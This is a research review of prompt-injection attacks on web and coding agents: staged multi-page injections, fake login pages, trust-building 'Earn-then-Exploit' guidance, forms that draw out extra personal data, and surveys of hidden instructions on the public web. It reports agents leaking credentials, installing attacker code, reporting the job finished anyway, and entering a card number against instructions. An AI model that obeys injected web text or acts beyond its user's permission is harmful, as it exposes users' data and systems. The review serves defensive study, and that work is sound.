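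WebTrap also requires more of the attacker than most single-page tests do. The attacker needs write access to three pages, knowledge of how the surrounding pages connect, and a user whose agent visits the first of the three. The success rates were measured with these conditions already met and on an agent without added defences. All five defences that Liu and colleagues tried on the website reduced the rates.

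Most of the evidence comes from one model. The researchers tried seven others on the 24 long GitLab pairs, with a single run per pair for three of them:

| Model | Took a step towards the attacker goal | Attacker goal completed | User task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 23 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 | 4 | 4 |

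With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the agent completed both goals in at most 4 of 24 runs. The attack was much less successful against these models, and it usually left the user without an answer, which removed its main advantage.

For the other four models, the researchers counted a pair as a success if any of three attempts worked, so these rates are not comparable with those in the table. The rates were 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% for Kimi K2, and 92% for both GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B are large open-weight models, but most of the seven models are smaller or cheaper versions, and none is a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

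*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included stronger commercial models in a related test. The agents used simulated tools such as email and messaging, not a browser. The test compared one direct injection with a series of up to five, each leading the agent a little further from the user's task. An attack counted as successful if the agent fully achieved the attacker's goal.

| Model | One injection | Series of injections |
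|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 resisted the single injection almost every time, but the series succeeded against it in about a fifth of cases. Resisting a single-page injection therefore does not guarantee that a model will resist a staged attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood both, so not all models share this weakness. The series also had an advantage unrelated to staging, because an attacking model rewrote each text in response to what the agent had done, while the single injection was a fixed message that researchers had used since 2024.

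In another of their tests, no text stated the attacker's task outright. For example, a user might tell a shopping agent to choose cheaper products, while product descriptions and search results repeatedly promoted other priorities, such as brand. Such content shifted GPT-5.1 away from the user's aim in 73.7% of cases, over three times its rate for the series of injections. The rate was 15.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result for GPT-5.1 resembles what Choi and colleagues found with false page data, which also contained no command.

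Newer models seem less likely to take even the first step. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on nine simulated websites. Their page-level attacks could span two pages, with a button or link on the first leading to the rest of the injection on the second. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with the injected content in at most 5.4% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. An agent that ignores the injection on the first page never sees the rest. Across all eight agents, attacks succeeded in 20.4% of runs, but this average includes attacks that altered the user's own request, so it is not a success rate for two-page injections.

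These low figures do not show how the same models would respond to WebTrap. Its first text only gives directions to another page of the same site, so it may look more innocent than a pop-up or an advertisement.

### A login as a condition of the task

WebTrap's middle page presents the attacker's goal as something the user's task requires. LoginTrap, which researchers published in August 2026, uses the same idea in a shorter form. Text on one page makes logging in look necessary to continue, and a link leads to a fake login page. The attacker controls both pages but does not know what the user asked for or which agent will visit.

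The researchers cloned 80 web pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, service and information sites, and used 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information. They gave the agent invented personal details as background to each task and allowed it five steps. An attack succeeded if the agent opened the fake login page and typed some of those details into the form.

Browser Use agents running on four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2) clicked the false link in an average of 93% of runs and entered details in 86%. Gemini and Claude were the most consistent: after clicking the link, they usually went on to fill in the form. GPT-4o and DeepSeek more often left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the user's task. The researchers suggest that a model's ability to complete tasks helps the attacker once the model has accepted the login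 as part of the task.

They also ran GPT-4o in three agents (Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern). Depending on the agent, it clicked the link in 84% to 94% of runs and entered details in 68% to 89%. Skyvern has a separate component that checks the agent's progress, but such a check offers little protection if the agent already treats the login as progress.

In Browser Use, all 80 pages produced at least one leak within nine attempts on every model. Because each page had so many attempts, this result adds little to the 86% average.

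LoginTrap's rates are high partly because the agent's instructions already contained the personal details. The test also stops at the false form, so it does not show whether the agent would go on to finish the user's task, as WebTrap's dual-goal measure requires. It also did not include genuine login pages. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a gap, because without genuine pages for comparison it is unclear whether an agent judges logins badly or fills in every form it meets.

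Ahmed and colleagues paired each fake login with a genuine one from the same invented company. In one setting, the agent had access to the user's account details and had to sort an inbox. The user never asked it to log in anywhere, but one message linked to a login page. A leak means the agent submitted real account details to a fake page. The last column gives the share of genuine requests on which it submitted nothing.

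| Model | Leaked details | Did not act on a genuine request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20.3% | 59.4% |

These leak rates are far below LoginTrap's 86%. Most of the models are newer, but Ahmed and colleagues also used a simplified browser, messages that nobody had refined against a model, and emails instead of page text. The last column shows that some of the safety comes from inaction. That may be reasonable here, because an assistant told only to sort the inbox could properly leave a login to its user.

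When the user did ask for a login and supplied the link, the same five models leaked details to fake pages in 20% to 50% of runs. Agents are evidently much more likely to leak details when a login appears to be part of their task, which is the impression LoginTrap's text is written to create. In some scenarios, a second page requested more information after the login, and agents that had submitted the password also entered identity and financial details.

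## Laboratory tests with helpful websites and ordinary forms

A website can get an agent to do more than its user wanted without hidden text or a fake login page. Two studies from November 2026 tested this. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) set up websites that gave correct, useful guidance and then made an improper request. Cheong and colleagues used ordinary forms with a field for something the user had not supplied.

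### Correct help before an improper request

Xu and colleagues call their attack Earn-then-Exploit. An agent searches the web for help with a work task and finds an attacker's site. The first five pages give real help, and the agent can check each piece, for example by testing whether a connection now works. The sixth page presents an action outside the user's task as the next required step.

In one scenario, the agent had to set up a link that carries order data between a company's systems. It installed a connector from the site, and the data arrived correctly. The last page then listed a package of rules, also from the site, as mandatory. Although the job was already done, the agent loaded the package, which let the attacker run code in the company's order system. The agent then reported that everything was finished.

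The researchers built 56 simulated workplaces by combining eight kinds of work, such as procurement and personnel records, with seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data or permanently deleting files. In every workplace, the agent had a legitimate way to finish its task without the harmful action. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful change took effect on the company's server, regardless of what the agent reported. The researchers ran each attack up to twice per workplace and counted it as successful if either run succeeded.

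The researchers tested three coding agents, which write and run programs and can also search the web and operate business systems: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash, and QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. For comparison, they tried four kinds of ordinary prompt injection aimed at the same harmful actions.

| Attack | Codex | ZCode | QwenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn-then-Exploit | 85.7% | 67.9% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
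| Injection written to fit the page | 23.2% | 25.0% | 48.2% | 32.1% |
| Injection refined through trial and error | 14.3% | 25.0% | 42.9% | 27.4% |
| Fixed text that claims authority | 14.3% | 19.6% | 30.4% | 21.4% |
| Plain instruction | 16.1% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| Help only, no improper request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Because each attack had two chances to succeed, 71.4% overstates how often an attack would succeed on a single visit. If the two attempts were independent, the success rate for one attempt was between 47% and 71%, depending on how much the workplaces differed in difficulty.

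Coding agents often hold company credentials and can run programs, so a successful attack on one can do more damage than an attack on an agent confined to a browser. Xu and colleagues did not test browser agents, so the rates may not carry over to them.

### How much the help contributed

The four injections in the table had no helpful steps before them. To separate the effect of these steps from that of the final page, the researchers tested Codex and ZCode with zero to five helpful steps. They did the same for the two strongest injections.

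| Attack | Agent | No help | Five instances of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn-then-Exploit | Codex | 25.0% | 85.7% |
| Earn-then-Exploit | ZCode | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| Injection written to fit the page | Codex | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Injection written to fit the page | ZCode | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| Injection refined through trial and error | Codex | 14.3% | 32.1% |
| Injection refined through trial and error | ZCode | 25.0% | 51.8% |

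For Earn-then-Exploit, the increases are too large to be chance. On Codex, the 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 38% without help and 74% to 93% with five instances. On ZCode, it is 26% to 51% without help and 55% to 79% with five instances.

The help seems to have worked differently on the two agents. On ZCode, it raised the success rate of each of the three attacks by roughly 30 percentage points, so its effect hardly depended on what followed it. On Codex, it added 61 points to Earn-then-Exploit but only 9 and 18 to the two injections. Without help, Earn-then-Exploit succeeded against Codex in 14 of 56 workplaces, one more than the injection written to fit the page. Its large advantage on Codex came from combining the help with a final request that seemed to continue it.

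Xu and colleagues describe the effect as trust-like behaviour and do not claim that agents trust a website as a person would. A simpler possible explanation is that the five helpful steps make the agent's history longer. Liu and colleagues found that a model was more likely to continue along a path when the history was longer. A test in which the help came from one site and the improper request from another could distinguish trust in a source from the effect of a longer history, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

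A sender's history of legitimate requests can also make agents more careful. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a test in which a user allowed an agent to handle certain requests from a particular sender, who later asked for something outside that permission. When this was the sender's first request, the agents carried it out in 30% to 36% of cases. After a series of legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5.4.

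The two results are compatible. The sender's earlier requests were examples of what the user had permitted, so the last one stood out. In Earn-then-Exploit, the earlier pages showed only that the site's guidance was correct, not what the user would permit. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also used no persuasion in the final request, and warn that an attacker who shapes the early exchanges could expand what an agent thinks it may do.

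### Persuasion on the final page

The final page used five types of persuasion: appeals to policy, an apparent shortcut, threatened losses, time pressure and official-looking branding. Xu and colleagues removed one type at a time and kept the five instances of help. The attack's success rate fell from 67.9% to between 41% and 54% on ZCode, and from 85.7% to between 12.5% and 29% on Codex. The Codex results were close to or below the 25% that the complete final page achieved without help, so help alone did not make Codex follow whatever the final page asked. Removing the appeals to policy had the largest effect on both agents, although neither could check that the policies existed.

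The paper's breakdown by type of harm contradicts itself, so it is less clear which kinds the agents caused most often. According to its totals, all three agents sent an unauthorised statement to outsiders in all eight workplaces that tested this. According to its discussion of individual agents, however, ZCode resisted almost every such attack, and QwenCode resisted them more often than other kinds. The overall success rates do not depend on this breakdown.

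ZCode resisted better with the older GLM-5.1, where its rate was 25.0%, than with the newer GLM-5.3-Flash, where it was 67.9%. Xu and colleagues report that the older model ran more checks and more often rejected suspicious steps, while the newer one moved through the task more efficiently. This comparison covers only two models, and "Flash" usually denotes a lighter, faster version, so age may not explain the difference. Still, the result shows that a newer model is not always harder to deceive.

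The attack also depends on the agent finding the site. The researchers put the helpful pages for all 56 tasks on the public web and let ZCode search with Bing. ZCode found the intended page in 46 cases and used its guidance in 43. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective on the public web, but these pages contained no improper requests, so the test shows only that an agent will find and follow guidance from an unfamiliar site. An attacker would also have to know a company's systems well enough to write guidance for a specific task, so the method is better suited to chosen targets than to the general public.

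### A form with a missing answer

Cheong and colleagues study GapLeak, an attack by the operator of a website where the user wants to submit a form. The operator controls the form's fields, the guidance next to them and the error messages.

The user gives the agent a summary with everything the form requires except one item. That item is in other files or account pages that the agent can open but the researchers treat as off limits. They call this mismatch an information gap. A person might leave the field blank or ask the user. An agent that looks for the answer also reads other private information, and the form's guidance suggests that such information would be useful. For example, the guidance may recommend adding a second contact person to make follow-up easier.

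The four tasks were a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. The researchers used three agent frameworks: Browser Use, Agent-E and DoBrowser, a commercial Chrome extension. They paired each with five or six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran every combination of task, framework and model ten times, for 640 runs per condition. The people and their records were invented.

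The average disclosure of about 37% combines two scores, both calculated only from runs in which the agent completed the task. The first, which averaged 36.2%, measures how much of the user's own information the agent gave away beyond what the task required. The second, which averaged 38.6%, is the share of available details about other people, such as relatives or referees, that the agent submitted. The combined figure is therefore not the percentage of runs in which an agent leaked something.

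The score for the user's own information averages the percentage of sensitive categories disclosed and the same percentage weighted by sensitivity. The product return has five categories whose weights total 16, including 5 for billing details. An agent that disclosed only billing details would get 20% (one of five categories) and 31% (5 of 16), for a score of about 26%.

The scores leave out failed runs, so they can miss leaks. A form with an invalid answer in one field still sends the other fields to the website. Agent-E, for example, scored 0% for the user's own information in travel booking, yet it disclosed some in 26% of all its travel-booking runs. Its low scores on most tasks also reflect its difficulty with the forms, since it completed only 10% to 20% of its runs. DoBrowser disclosed the most, with scores of 66% to 79% on every task except the job application. The researchers suggest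 that this is because it reads a page and acts on it in one step, with no separate planning stage.

"Unauthorised" is also the researchers' term. In their prompts, they told the agent to start with the summary, said where the other materials were and did not forbid using them, so an agent could reasonably have taken this as permission to look further. Sending a relative's phone number to a shop because a form had an optional field for it is harder to defend.

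In another condition, the agent received explicit rules about which files it could use and which fields it could fill. The share of all runs that ended with a completed task and no unauthorised disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3%, while task completion fell to 29.8%. About 78% of the completed runs therefore followed the rules. The introduction states that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks, but the paper's reported rates do not support that figure.

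### The guidance and the gap

To measure the effect of the guidance alone, Cheong and colleagues gave Browser Use all of the user's ordinary materials, so no information was missing. They compared a neutral form with one that encouraged extra answers. The table shows the average disclosure of the user's own information across six models, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Neutral form | Form with guidance |
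|---|---|---|
| Job application | 15% (10–23%) | 33% (18–64%) |
| Product return | 0.4% (0–3%) | 34% (0–92%) |
| Travel booking | 1% (0–6%) | 46% (32–60%) |
| Medical intake | 54% (31–77%) | 68% (53–81%) |

Guidance increased the average on every task, but its effect depended on the model. In the product return, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 3% to 92% and GPT-5.4 from 0% to 86%, while three other models disclosed nothing with either form. Only completed tasks count, so some of these figures are based on very few runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, completed one travel booking in ten with each form.

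Agents already disclosed a lot on the medical form without any encouragement. They routinely filled in the neutral version's optional fields for insurance details and family contacts. The scoring counts every optional field as unauthorised, although many patients would complete some of them.

The researchers then kept the guidance and compared a summary that lacked one item with a complete one. They conclude that the missing item is the main cause of disclosure and that supplying it reduces disclosure by more than half. Some differences were large. In the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58.1% with an item missing and 0% with the complete summary. On the medical form, it scored 81.3% and 44.5%.

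Two of the four tasks do not fit this conclusion well. In the job application, the missing item was an email address. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented one in every run without disclosing it, but failed the task because the address was wrong. Cheong and colleagues suggest that an email address, unlike an order number, is easy to make up because it has a predictable form.

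In travel booking, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. They filled in the required fields easily, then followed the guidance and added payment details and other people's contact information. When the summary was incomplete, they tended to do the minimum and leave optional fields blank.

The experiment also did not test a neutral form with one item missing, so it cannot isolate the effect of the missing item. With a neutral form and a complete summary, agents completed 83.3% of tasks and disclosed nothing unauthorised. With guidance, they disclosed information whether or not an item was missing. The results show that a missing item often adds to the effect of guidance, but not that it matters more than guidance or would cause much disclosure by itself.

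### Fields that do not belong

Agents sometimes supply sensitive information even when a page contains no injected instructions or deceptive text. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six agent designs on pages with such text and on pages that only gave the agent an opportunity to do something unsafe, such as a course-selection form with a field for a credit-card number. They excluded cases in which the agent could not perform the unsafe action even when asked directly.

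The pages without attack text were often about as effective as those with it. SeeAct took the unsafe action on 50.0% of them, compared with 49.4% of the pages with injected instructions. A text-based version of Browser Use did so on 41.3%, compared with 36.3% of the pages with deceptive text. Based on the agents' logs, this may be because openly suspicious wording sometimes made the model refuse, whereas an out-of-place field gave it no warning.

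This makes the results of some injection experiments harder to interpret. The injection pages in *Harness Matters* came from EIA, a test by Liao and colleagues that used invisible form fields. Some of EIA's success may have come from the fields alone. To measure how much the injected text adds, an experiment needs a version of the page without it.

An agent can also become less cautious during a task. In one run, Skyvern had to complete a job application that ended with a credit-card field, under instructions not to provide sensitive information. At first it refused to fill in the field. It then failed to notice that it had submitted the form successfully and kept starting again. After several attempts, it decided that the card number was necessary and entered it, although its instructions had not changed.

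### Injection, fraud or misjudged authority

Researchers disagree about what to call such cases. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a form of social engineering, the manipulation of people through false identities, pressure or misplaced trust. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate in *When Bots Take the Bait*. They tested pages that used false urgency, rewards or borrowed identities but contained no injected command. These attacks succeeded in 67.5% of cases on average across five agent frameworks, with GPT-4o as the default model.

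Some evidence suggests that resisting commands and resisting deception are different abilities. In He, Han and colleagues' *SEA* (2026), an AI model playing a con artist messaged agents in a chat and tried to obtain money or private information. On the Chinese-language tasks, the con artist succeeded against GPT-6 in 16.9% of cases, and in 42.5% when it added injected commands. Against Claude Opus 4.6, adding commands reduced the rate from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because they made the model more wary. Across 11 models, agents checked only about 14.5% of the claims that needed verification. These attacks did not involve web pages, so the rates are not directly comparable with those for websites.

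The final page of Earn-then-Exploit is prompt injection if that term covers any outside text that a model treats as an instruction. It is also fraud, because it falsely presents a harmful action as necessary. GapLeak fits neither category well, because a form has to tell people what to enter and a website can request optional information without making a false statement. The agent's mistake is to treat the website's request as the user's permission.

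Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that prompt injection in general is becoming a problem of this kind. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act if the approval is real and refuse if it is not, so it cannot decide just by checking whether the email contains an instruction. They apply contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by its sender, recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. On this view, an order number can properly go to the shop that sold the item, but sharing a relative's phone number with the shop needs a separate justification.

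They also argue that no agent can always get this right. Suppose a real approval and a forged one look identical to the agent, and it acts on such emails with probability *q*. It will carry out a forged request with probability *q* and wrongly refuse a real one with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates add to 1, so reducing one increases the other. The agent can avoid this trade-off only with further evidence, such as a company record or an answer from the user. The argument does not show how often such cases arise.

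Neither November study tests that trade-off much. Every task in Earn-then-Exploit had a safe alternative, so an agent lost nothing by refusing the final request. GapLeak left out one item that the form required, but its score counts every optional disclosure as a mistake. In real use, some unfamiliar requests are necessary and some optional details are worth giving.

The classification matters because each one points to a different defence:

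| | Earn-then-Exploit | GapLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Text that a filter could detect | A request on the last page, in ordinary business language | None |
| False claim that the agent could check | That the harmful action is necessary | None |
| Missing permission | The user never approved the action | The user never offered the information |

Filters for injected commands, the natural defence against injection, may miss text that works with the user's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that such text blends in, while text that tries to override an agent's instructions can be recognisable by its wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter from Meta, on pairs of emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed an authorisation the user had not given. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where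 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares this kind of detection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Checking for fraud, by verifying who runs a website and whether its claims are true, would help an agent against impostors and false deadlines. It would not stop GapLeak, where the website can belong to the real shop, and it would only partly protect against Earn-then-Exploit, where most of the content passes every check. Nor would it establish that a request is authorized, since even an honest supplier has no right to change a customer's security settings.

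If the problem is authority, the defence has to limit what the agent can do based on a web page's content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends fixed limits on a language model's actions. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that someone with fewer privileges can always trick into using its own. The two November studies propose similar defences, action-authorization separation and submission-time verification, which check an action or a completed form against what the user or the company has allowed.

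Such checks need a clear statement of what the user allows. In another test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, an email thread contained both a task the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. But users seldom state such limits in advance, and a website's operator can always add a field that the user did not foresee.

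## Surveys of instructions hidden on the public web

To find out how common injected instructions are on the public web, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites. The pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. A program picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, and the researchers then checked the matches by hand.

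The researchers confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about eight pages per million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 sites. Only the Common Crawl figure can be used as a rate, because the researchers targeted likely cases in the other two searches.

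At that rate, an agent that opened twenty random pages per task would encounter an injected instruction in about one in 6,200 tasks. Real agents do not choose pages at random, and their ordinary exposure should be lower because injected instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. However, rates were elevated in job listings, shopping and web hosting, even among some popular sites.

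The instructions also come from fewer authors than one might expect from the total. The researchers grouped near-identical wordings into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instructions. The most common template appeared 3,504 times.

Most of the text (78.4%) was in the site's own content, 20.1% was in material a platform hosts for others, and only 1.4% came from user interactions such as comments. Attacks like those in the WASP benchmark therefore make up very little of what the survey found. They may be more common on social media and on pages behind logins, which Common Crawl mostly does not cover.

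### Where the instructions were

About half of the instructions were in response headers.

| Place | Instructions | Share | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | 51% | 1,648 |
| Page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% | 330 |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% | 76 |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% | 48 |
| Meta tags and page titles | 221 | 1% | 68 |

Many of the headers may never reach a browser agent, because the agent's software normally leaves them out. Excluding the headers leaves about 7,500 instructions (half of the total) on roughly 400 sites (a fifth of the total).

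The number of headers that are injections is also debatable. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, scanned 217 million Common Crawl responses for Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for AI agents. The scan found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues' figures imply that a sample of that size would contain around 800 pages with injected headers. The two studies probably use different criteria to distinguish notices to AI systems from attempts to redirect them.

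Accessibility attributes, which several laboratory tests used, hardly appear in these surveys. Khodayari and colleagues mention alt text as a hiding place, but their breakdown by element type has only one instruction in an image. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes one live case as abuse of accessibility attributes, but the attribute was aria-hidden, which makes browsers leave an element out of the accessibility tree. An agent that read only the tree would not have received the text.

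Only the 4,608 instructions in page elements could be visible to ordinary visitors, so the researchers opened those pages in a browser in January 2026. They found that 2,703 of the instructions were hidden and 236 were visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. The most common ways of hiding the text were giving it low contrast, covering it with another element, and placing it outside the visible area.

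Some of this "hidden" text may be readable. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Many sites use pale grey text below this ratio that most people can read.

### What the instructions ask for

An instruction can have more than one purpose, so these counts add up to more than the total.

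| Purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but with only 2,042 sites in total, at least 1,617 must have had instructions of both kinds. A site owner who tells a scraper to return nonsense may only want to keep an AI company from using the site's text.

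The main targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk, followed by AI search and summary tools. Browser agents are more likely to encounter the bot-detection texts, some of which are in sign-up forms and job applications. These texts are instructions for an AI system to include a telltale word or phrase in its answer. An agent that complied could get its user's job application rejected, although it may be reasonable for the employer to want to identify automated applicants.

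Few instructions were meant to cause purchases, account changes or password leaks like those in the laboratory tests. Of the 13 meant to obtain data, nine targeted the AI system's own instructions and four targeted secrets such as access keys. Another 157, on 24 sites, contained commands to delete files or databases or do similar damage.

### How long they stay online

The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already contained an injected instruction three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier.

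These figures show the age of instructions that were still online in October 2025, not how long a typical one lasts. The search would have missed an instruction added in January 2025 and deleted in June. The researchers reopened the pages with instructions in page elements in an ordinary browser, in case the sites were showing automated visitors something different. By January 2026, 34% of those instructions were gone, which suggests a faster turnover for text in page elements.

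### Whether models follow them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to this text. They randomly chose 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four representations, for a total of 5,200 runs. A run counted as compliance if the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page.

| Representation | Followed the instruction | No usable output |
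|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to lost structure. HTML shows that a sentence is in a comment or has a font size of zero, which may lead a model to treat it as separate from the article. A text extractor removes those signs and places the sentence among the ordinary ones. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, because HTML is also much longer and an injected sentence makes up a smaller part of the input. Labeling the injected sentences as "hidden" in the plain text could separate the two explanations.

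The low compliance rates for HTML and raw responses understate the risk because many of these inputs were too long for the model, and a model that produces no summary cannot follow an injected instruction. Without the failed runs, compliance would be about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text. Even these figures may be too low, because the small models that failed most often were also the most likely to comply. They followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

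The plain-text rate may be too low for a different reason. Extractors usually drop headers, comments and meta tags, so some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the models as plain text.

In a small test reported in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six hidden instructions for AI assistants, then asked an assistant about the bins. Four of the six instructions passed through the text extractor.

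| Hiding place | Text extractor | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the code | no | yes | no | no |
| Text with its display turned off | yes | yes | no | no |
| White text on a white background | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alt text of an image | no | yes | yes | no |
| One-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers | yes | yes | no | no |
| Visible note to AI assistants | yes | yes | yes | yes |

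The extractor and the accessibility tree each leave out text that the other includes, so switching from one to the other would change which attacks reach the agent but would not stop them all. Saxton asked the question through three setups, one of which could write files, run commands and send email. All three gave the correct collection days and prices, reported the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. The test covered only one page and three runs, so it is better evidence about extractors than about how well models resist injected instructions.

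In the larger experiment, models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). This is far below most of the laboratory rates, but the people who wrote the web instructions were addressing any AI system that read the page, without knowing its task. In the TRAP benchmark, injected text was more effective when it mentioned the user's task. The low rate therefore applies to the generic text now on the web, not to attacks tailored to a particular task. The experiment also tested only summaries, so it cannot show whether a model would have gone on to click or buy something.

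Models did not always mention the instructions they ignored. The two closed-source models, including GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, and small models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

### What a phrase search misses

In the survey, 99% of the instructions were meant to replace the AI system's task outright. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defences should look for this pattern first. But their program searched for known injection phrases, many of which are commands to ignore earlier instructions, so it was bound to find mostly text of this kind. The survey cannot show how common subtler approaches are.

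The researchers describe their count as a lower bound. It leaves out instructions that avoid the usual phrases, most text in other languages, and words inside images. Labels written for the accessibility tree and text optimized for one model by automated search may also lack these phrases. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

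The search examined each page separately, which makes influence spread over several pages especially hard to find. The first page of a staged injection may look harmless by itself, and forms like GapLeak's contain no injected command. The survey reports no such cases, but this is not evidence that they are rare.

### Reports from Google and security companies

In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases. Gemini, its AI model, sorted the matches by intent, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles that explain prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests to stay away, and helpful guidance on summarising a page. One site tried to send AI visitors to a second page that never finished loading.

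Google found few attempts to steal data and did not find the more advanced methods in large numbers. It reported a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, but this figure is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. If there were fewer than about 90 malicious cases in November, chance could easily explain a rise of that size. A single copied template could also produce it.

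*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming. It concludes from the company's own monitoring data that attackers are actively using prompt injection. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The report gives no totals, so these percentages don't show how common the attacks are.

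The two companies disagree partly because they judge seriousness differently. Unit 42 rates an injection by the harm it would do if it worked, so a one-line comment containing a command to delete a database is critical even if no agent would obey it. Google considered such simple commands unlikely to succeed and attributed most of them to people running experiments or playing pranks.

Unit 42 also classified 37.8% of the injections as visible text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of their 15,387 (1.5%) as visible. The academic survey included headers and used a strict contrast rule, which probably explains part of the gap.

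Some of Unit 42's twelve examples look like fraud. A page selling military glasses contained 24 injections meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve a scam advertisement, although Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real review system. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a stranger. The case counts from different reports cannot be added together because some cases appear in more than one. The site with the $5,000 instruction is also among Sewani's ten cases, and the running-shoe site is also in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026).

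Zscaler, another security company, linked the running-shoe site to a group of at least ten similar sites. The main example was a fake documentation site for a Python library. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it, and used structured data and off-screen text to present a $3 licence key as the solution to an error. As with LoginTrap's false logins, the payment appeared to be a step in the user's task.

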